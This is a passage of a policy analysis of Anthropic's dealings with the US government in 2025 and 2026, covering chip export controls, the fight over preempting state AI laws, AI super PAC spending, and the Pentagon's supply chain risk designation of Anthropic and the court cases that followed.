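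Anthropic had already lost another argument by then. In May the administration withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, as Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, noted. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that threshold lowered to prevent smuggling. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. Withdrawal was closest to the position of Google, which had complained about the burden on American cloud companies. Nvidia had also attacked the rule in public.

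On 14 July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would license H20 sales after all. The Action Plan, released nine days later, called denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security" and recommended using location verification to find smuggled chips. Anthropic quoted the first passage back to the administration and said it strongly agreed.

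The company then explained that newer models perform better when they get more computing power while working on a task. A chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data in and out of memory, limits how much of that work it can do. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20 but struggled to produce enough of them, and no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Selling the H20 would therefore relieve a shortage China could not easily fix by itself. Anthropic also argued that the sales would not persuade Beijing to give up its own chip industry.

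The administration instead loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The Commerce Department issued a rule allowing these sales in January 2026. Under the rule, the department reviews applications case by case, requires independent testing of the chips in the United States, and limits shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia reported in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

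Nvidia has a much stronger claim to influence than Anthropic does, because policy changed in the direction Nvidia wanted, against the advice of well-connected opponents. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Both companies were on good terms with the administration, so access alone can't explain Nvidia's success.

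Other factors favored Nvidia. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and he argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government also got a share of the money from the sales. Even so, Trump excluded Nvidia's newest chips from the December decision.

### From the September dinner to the December visit

On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a White House dinner for technology executives. Altman, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft attended, but Amodei did not. His absence does not prove that the praise had failed, because Huang was also absent and Nvidia was doing very well. Anthropic still had some access. Its head of external affairs attended the White House's AI education event, as Amodei later pointed out.

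Anthropic's July statement praising the plan did not address several grievances within the administration, which outweighed any goodwill it earned. Semafor reported that White House staff resented Anthropic's hiring of Biden's AI officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the National Security Council. Officials also still resented the company's opposition to the moratorium. In September, Semafor reported that Anthropic's refusal to let law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance had annoyed officials too.

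Sacks made his accusation of regulatory capture in October, less than three months after Anthropic had applauded a plan he had helped write. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of AI. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". Later that week he denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic and noted that it had approved Claude for use across the government.

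Amodei's reply of 21 October was conciliatory. He called the Pentagon the Department of War, strongly agreed with a recent remark by Vance about maximising AI's benefits, and recalled a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He listed Anthropic's public praise of the Action Plan among its points of agreement with the administration. On hiring, he answered that Anthropic had recruited from both parties and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. To rebut the charge of political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most other major providers' models.

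Amodei kept his policy positions, however. He defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for California's SB 53. He also wrote that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", and named two Republican senators who agreed with him, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. Anthropic had given up revenue for this position by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. Amodei was trying to show, without asking for forgiveness, that his company was not an enemy of the administration.

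In December he visited Washington to repair the relationship. That same month, Trump approved the H200 sales and signed an executive order against state AI laws. The visit may have improved relations with individual officials, but policy moved further from Anthropic's position on two of the issues it cared about most.

### Did the praise protect anything?

A more favourable reading is that the praise preserved CAISI and the company's government contracts, though it was never likely to lead to new policy.

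The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that praise changed policy on CAISI. The Commerce Department had renamed and kept the body in June, and the White House had settled its role before Anthropic's praise. Public support from the companies may still have helped CAISI afterwards, particularly when it needed money or staff, but CAISI depended more on their willingness to share models and technical knowledge. Anthropic had signed a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor under Biden, and could have continued that work without praising the rest of the plan.

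The Pentagon also awarded its $200 million agreement about a week before the plan came out. Anthropic's deal to offer Claude across the federal government for $1 followed in August, so praise could have helped there, but OpenAI and Google reached similar deals. Since none of the leading companies attacked the plan, there is no way to know what would have happened if one had.

The fear behind the praise was still reasonable. In early 2026 the government showed it would cut off a supplier over a disagreement, and an openly hostile response in July 2025 might have caused that break sooner. Sacks's remark about the approval of Claude is some evidence that ordinary business could continue during a public quarrel. Lobbying may have done as much as the praise to keep that business going. Transformer reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, compared with OpenAI's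 $620,000.

At most, the praise helped Anthropic remain a government supplier for a while longer. The company gave up little independence, because it published its objections in the same statement as the praise and kept repeating them. In January 2026, weeks after visiting Washington, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

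## What did opposing preemption achieve, and what did it cost?

In May 2025, two months before it applauded the Action Plan, Anthropic was trying to defeat the administration's most ambitious proposal on AI law, a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, including laws against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. The House of Representatives passed the bill that month by a single vote. The clause had attracted so little attention that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without noticing it.

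### How the moratorium failed

Anthropic first opposed the moratorium privately, urging members of Congress to vote against it, Semafor reported on 30 May, citing two people familiar with the matter. Amodei made the case publicly in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He called the motives behind the moratorium understandable but said it was "far too blunt an instrument", because AI might change the world within two years and nobody could say what would happen in ten. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

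Amodei proposed a national transparency standard instead. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies, and say what they had done about the results. The national standard could then replace state laws. So Amodei objected to preempting state laws without a national standard, not to preemption itself.

In March, OpenAI had proposed a different trade, in which it would accept voluntary reviews of its models in return for relief from state laws. Lehane said part of the incentive was that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

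Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban through other groups. INCOMPAS, a trade association that counts all three as members, lobbied the Senate for it, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* noted that none of the three would comment on the lobbying. American Edge, a group that Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, bought more than $1 million of advertising in favour of the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its March submission to the White House, yet Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as a top priority for both Microsoft and Meta. These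 companies could support the ban without their chief executives having to defend it, whereas Amodei had argued against it under his own name.

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that $500 million of new broadband money depended on states not regulating AI. That gave Republican senators another reason to dislike it. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some thought their own states had good AI laws, and others did not want to endanger popular internet grants.

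Cruz nearly saved the moratorium by agreeing on a five-year version that exempted certain laws with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on privacy and children's online safety. The deal collapsed on the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour.

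### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

AI companies' opposition to preemption probably achieved little, because the other opponents didn't need an AI company to persuade them that states should keep their powers. They included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also campaigned against the ban. Greene called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the whole bill if the clause came back to the House, as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reported. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so her threat mattered more than an article by a chief executive.

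The lopsided vote also makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Once the compromise had failed, senators had little reason to publicly support preemption when it was going to lose. The real contest was to win over Blackburn and a few other Republicans in the days before the vote, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic swayed any of them.

Supporters of the ban said that a patchwork of state laws would cripple American AI developers. Anthropic could counter this in a way governors could not, because it was a leading American AI developer and said it would rather have the patchwork than nothing. That may have made some senators more comfortable voting against the ban. Amodei has claimed no more than a share of the credit, writing in his October 2025 statement that Anthropic "(and many other organizations)" had disagreed with the provision.

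Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor report, had predicted in May that the lobbying would make little difference, because the ban already faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts. He thought Anthropic's best chance of influence would have been to shape Trump's executive orders from the inside. He also thought opposition might help the company in the long term, since researchers might find it more principled and a later president might be friendlier.

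### California's SB 53

With the moratorium gone, states could keep legislating, and California was the first to regulate the most advanced models. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* contrasted this penalty with the weaker enforcement in later federal drafts.

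These requirements are modest compared with those in the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm before release and let the state sue them over it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. One of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, built SB 53 around the group's advice. Advocacy groups such as Encode sponsored it, Anthropic endorsed it in early September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

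Anthropic has a stronger claim to influence here than in the Senate, because the final law contains the exemption for smaller companies that Anthropic says it helped shape. 404 Media reads Amodei's account as saying that Anthropic withheld its support until that exemption was in place. But the evidence about who proposed it comes from Amodei, and lawmakers who wanted to avoid another veto had their own reasons to spare small companies.

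OpenAI tried to limit the bill's reach. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with state law. He argued that Chinese companies would ignore state rules and would benefit if inconsistent standards slowed their American competitors. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that California and New York passed their rules for AI developers after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists". The resulting type of law gives OpenAI a stable set of obligations and little new liability for catastrophic harm. If that account is right, OpenAI helped shape the state rules even though it had wanted states not to regulate, which is partly why safety advocates got less than they wanted.

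### The executive order of December 2025

After the White House failed to get preemption through Congress, Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, a week after Amodei had been in Washington to repair relations. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered most burdensome. States on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. It also called for the administration's technology advisers to draft a law overriding state rules, except on child safety and a few other subjects.

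A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated on the subject or given an agency the power to regulate it, and Congress had done neither for frontier AI. The task force could still argue in court that a state law breached the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate trade, but a judge would have to agree. Agencies could attach conditions to grants only where Congress had left them that discretion. The order could therefore make a state legislature hesitate, which may have been much of its purpose. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, described the order as a cheque written by Sacks that his allies then had to cash by getting a law through Congress.

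States soon went ahead with their own laws. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers similar to California's. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in the spring of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In March the White House published a legislative framework that again focused on preempting the states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The coming AI backlash*.

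On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, which suggests that the executive order had not already done so. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to carry out cyberattacks persuaded Trahan. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

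By then the companies' reactions had moved closer together. A week after the draft appeared, Anthropic urged Washington not to block state rules until federal standards were in place, as The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now supports preempting state laws on frontier safety "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", and wants that framework to require government evaluations of the most capable models, whereas in March 2025 the company had offered voluntary reviews. OpenAI's new position is close to what Amodei had argued for in June 2025, although OpenAI had its own reasons to move, since it could accept the state laws it had helped write. For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the order offered a weaker version of what their trade association had failed to get from the Senate. Meta also tried to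 influence the states directly, through elections.

### The election money

Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but that difference probably mattered to few politicians.

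Meta set up its own groups, announcing one for California in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states a month later. It promised them tens of millions of dollars. They concentrate on state races, so the federal totals below leave out most of their spending.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By the election its contributions had reached $40 million, according to Gage. Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave to the related super PACs, one supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans. Unlike an op-ed, the company's contributions made it a major political donor with an obvious interest in who would write the rules, even though it had accused others of trying to buy lax ones.

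The two networks fought their most expensive battle in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a critic of the industry.

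In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races still open. Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its candidates lost all three competitive races that Gage identifies. The largest was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

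Public First did better, though whether its candidates won depended almost entirely on their party. Four Democrats whom Gage names as its candidates won, including Wiener, the author of SB 53, who is going to Congress. Of the five Republicans she names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. A Democratic wave would have produced the same pattern without any spending on AI. Gage gives a similar warning about the groups that attacked industry-friendly candidates. Those groups won all eleven of their contests, but most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

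The industry lost to well-funded opponents. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted more safeguards or more control over AI companies and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

It is harder to settle how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 40 of 41 local measures went against data centres. But pollsters who ask about an issue tend to find people who say it mattered. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He still expected the result to matter, because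 Leading the Future's power depended on politicians fearing it and they would fear it less after November.

If Hashim is right, Anthropic got something for its $40 million even if it elected nobody, because politicians who want strict rules now know that one rich network will attack them and another will help them. The election also changed the risks of being close to Trump. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to examine companies' financial ties to the administration and how the Pentagon's relationships with AI developers influenced its purchases.

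### What it cost at the White House

The earliest harm was ill will among White House staff, who in May 2025 complained about the company's lobbying against the moratorium and its hiring of Biden's officials. They had other complaints too. Semafor reported that Ben Buchanan, an adviser to the company who had helped design Biden's rules on chip exports, opposed Trump's deal to sell chips to the Gulf states. Amodei had also annoyed the staff by predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

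The role of preemption is clearer in October. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks attacked Anthropic, blaming it for the rush of state bills. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the fight was as much about state regulation as about federal rules, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identified the moratorium as the point of friction between Sacks and the company. The charge was exaggerated. States had considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, before Anthropic lobbied against any federal ban, and most state bills have nothing to do with frontier models. Still, it shows that Anthropic's opposition to preemption annoyed the official in charge.

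Evidence that the government withheld anything because of this quarrel is much harder to find. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and its deal to supply the rest of the federal government both came within two months of the Senate vote. If officials had wanted to punish the company for defeating the moratorium, they could easily have withheld either deal. They may not have coordinated well enough to do so, since Pentagon officials and the White House's AI staff were separate groups with different needs.

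The severe penalties came in 2026, and the government gave other reasons for them. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused its contract terms. The government cited security when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) described the Pentagon dispute as background to the restrictions and did not mention state laws. Officials might have been more patient with a company they did not already regard as an enemy, and the fight over preemption helped give Anthropic that reputation. But so did its hires, its limits on police use of Claude, and Amodei's support for Kamala Harris. No comparable company opposed the moratorium and avoided all the other quarrels, so nobody can measure how much that one position hurt Anthropic.

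Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That lobbying also covered export controls, cybersecurity and other subjects, and a company growing so quickly would have hired more lobbyists anyway. The $40 million for Public First Action is larger and more directly connected to the fight over who may regulate AI. It equals about 0.06% of the company's annual revenue, at the rate reported in August 2026.

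### Three federal bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Supporters of preemption have had to offer more for less since 2025.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | None |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | Five years, with exemptions | None |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and pressure through grants | None, but a request for a bill |
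| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Some laws overridden for three years | Risk plans and incident reports |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | One national standard in place of a patchwork | Audits, transparency and incident reports |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts | Stronger state laws survive | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models |

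The order was the only one of these proposals to take legal effect, and it was not a statute. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

The three bills in the last row would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but with different powers. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, who led the first version with her, has not formally joined the new one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third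 parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

None of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which they write is "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Just after the election, Hashim still expected a bill with some preemption, though a narrower form. Anthropic had expected some preemption too. Its own draft bill, leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws. Congress's proposals now go further on this point than the company asked, so they are hard to credit to Anthropic. Anthropic did help defeat the moratorium, and that defeat kept state laws in place long enough to become the minimum that a federal bill has to match. But the Mythos model and the voters then did more to change what Congress would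 consider than anything Anthropic had said about preemption.

Trump can still veto any of these bills. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override him. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat and softer opposition from AI companies could lead Trump to sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier.

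## What followed when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted?

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. American defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and it was the first leading AI model to run on classified networks. The Pentagon had also cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

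Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Those two prohibitions became the red lines, but they were only written rules. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

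### The disputed clause

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put any-lawful-use terms into every contract for AI services.

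Anthropic had a different reason for each red line. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. That objection could cease to apply as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Government agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers. There are too many records for human staff to read, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Terms allowing any lawful use would not prevent this, since much of it may be lawful.

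The Pentagon argued that the government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military used Claude. Its reasoning was that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told him that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A military would understandably find that unacceptable. An early critique of the government's actions, published in the national security law outlet Lawfare, conceded that Claude did raise some concerns about vendor reliability.

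All of this is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a poor reason to punish a company that declines to sell, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument also assumes that others set the Pentagon's legal limits, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

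### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

The talks were polite in private but became entangled with a military operation. On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Michael wrote that the episode created doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

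On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk or to force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the same month that Anthropic loosened its safety policy.

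At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night, hours before the United States went to war with Iran.

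Accounts differ on the date of the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February. Michael completed the four-page memorandum justifying it on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The formal date is therefore 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

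The negotiations continued, however. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth declared the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

Later that day The Information published a message that it reported Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. In it, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He thought the government disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines. On 5 March he apologised for the tone and said that the message did not reflect his considered views.

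The leak can't have caused the designation, because Hegseth had already signed it. Nothing in the court record suggests that officials had seen the message by then, although Michael later cited it to justify what they had done. The leak may have prevented a settlement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The emails between Michael and Amodei in the record stop on the day of publication, with no explanation.

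### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on 28 February and announced additions on 2 March. Anthropic's draft clauses are not public, so the comparison below is between OpenAI's wording and the limits Anthropic described.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
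| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance, first version | No mass surveillance of Americans | No unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities |
| Surveillance, after 2 March | Unchanged | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
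| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Excluded unless the parties sign a further agreement |
| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, plus cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared staff |

On weapons, OpenAI got much less than Anthropic had wanted. Its clause forbids autonomy only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, senior review and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its contract refers to the directive as it stood when the parties signed, so a later, looser version would not apply. That reading would offer real protection if a court accepted it, but the public can't check it against the full contract.

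OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to what Anthropic wanted. The first version mostly restated existing law, which was Anthropic's complaint. The additions of 2 March mention commercially acquired data, the gap in the law that worried Anthropic most. The word "intentional" in the terms still leaves room for the government to say that it collected information on Americans by accident, and Anthropic had warned that Claude might gather more about them than its user meant it to. Even so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on lawful surveillance within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one.

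The criticism OpenAI received after its announcement probably explains part of this. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He also said that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic and should offer every company the same terms. If the additions were a response to the criticism, then Anthropic's refusal had some influence, though only on a rival's contract and not on the Pentagon's general policy. OpenAI's negotiators may deserve as much credit, since they were still talking to the Pentagon.

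OpenAI's technical arrangements are also hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation. OpenAI says it runs its models in the cloud and controls their safeguards, which would give it more opportunity to interfere than Anthropic had.

xAI asked for less. In February, before Anthropic's deadline, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and it has not published any exceptions. Google followed in April with a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose, The Information reported. That contract reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is for, with no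 right to stop other uses, is close to what the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic.

By the end of April, Anthropic was in the position of the company that held out alone in the two-company example, and the government had made sure that it lost more than sales.

### Who backed Anthropic in court

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows an unusually varied group of supporters, including former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan inside the White House, signed a brief for Anthropic with several think tanks and writers. OpenAI and Google employees also filed in support, but in a personal capacity.

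Microsoft backed Anthropic in the California case, filing its own brief on 10 March that asked the judge to pause the designation while the court considered it. Microsoft had business reasons to do so, as a Pentagon contractor that also builds Claude into its products and had agreed to invest in Anthropic. It is not among the supporters listed in the Washington case up to late April.

The other large companies left the matter to their trade associations, as they had with the moratorium. TechNet and three similar groups, whose members include Google and Meta, supported Anthropic in both courts. They told the California court that their members were already dealing with terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government could do to them what it had done to Anthropic, without any findings or process. This concern is narrower than the red lines, because a company could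 willingly accept any-lawful-use terms and still want assurance that the government won't treat it as an enemy over a contract dispute.

### Why two courts gave different answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems. A company can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court, so Anthropic filed its challenge in San Francisco, where it is based. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review orders under that law.

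On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction removed only the Pentagon's power to harm Anthropic's other business. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and lawfully switch to other suppliers, which was the power its argument about elected officials required.

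Lin made a final ruling on 27 August, deciding nearly every important question in Anthropic's favor. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that Michael had misunderstood how the company's technology worked. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. Updating the model requires training a new one, which the Pentagon tests before using. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

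Lin also concluded that officials had chosen the punishment before they had a justification for it. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before then, and it kept negotiating with the company afterwards. In the spring, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

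The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The three judges who took part in that order were divided by the May hearing. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," Judge Karen Henderson said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

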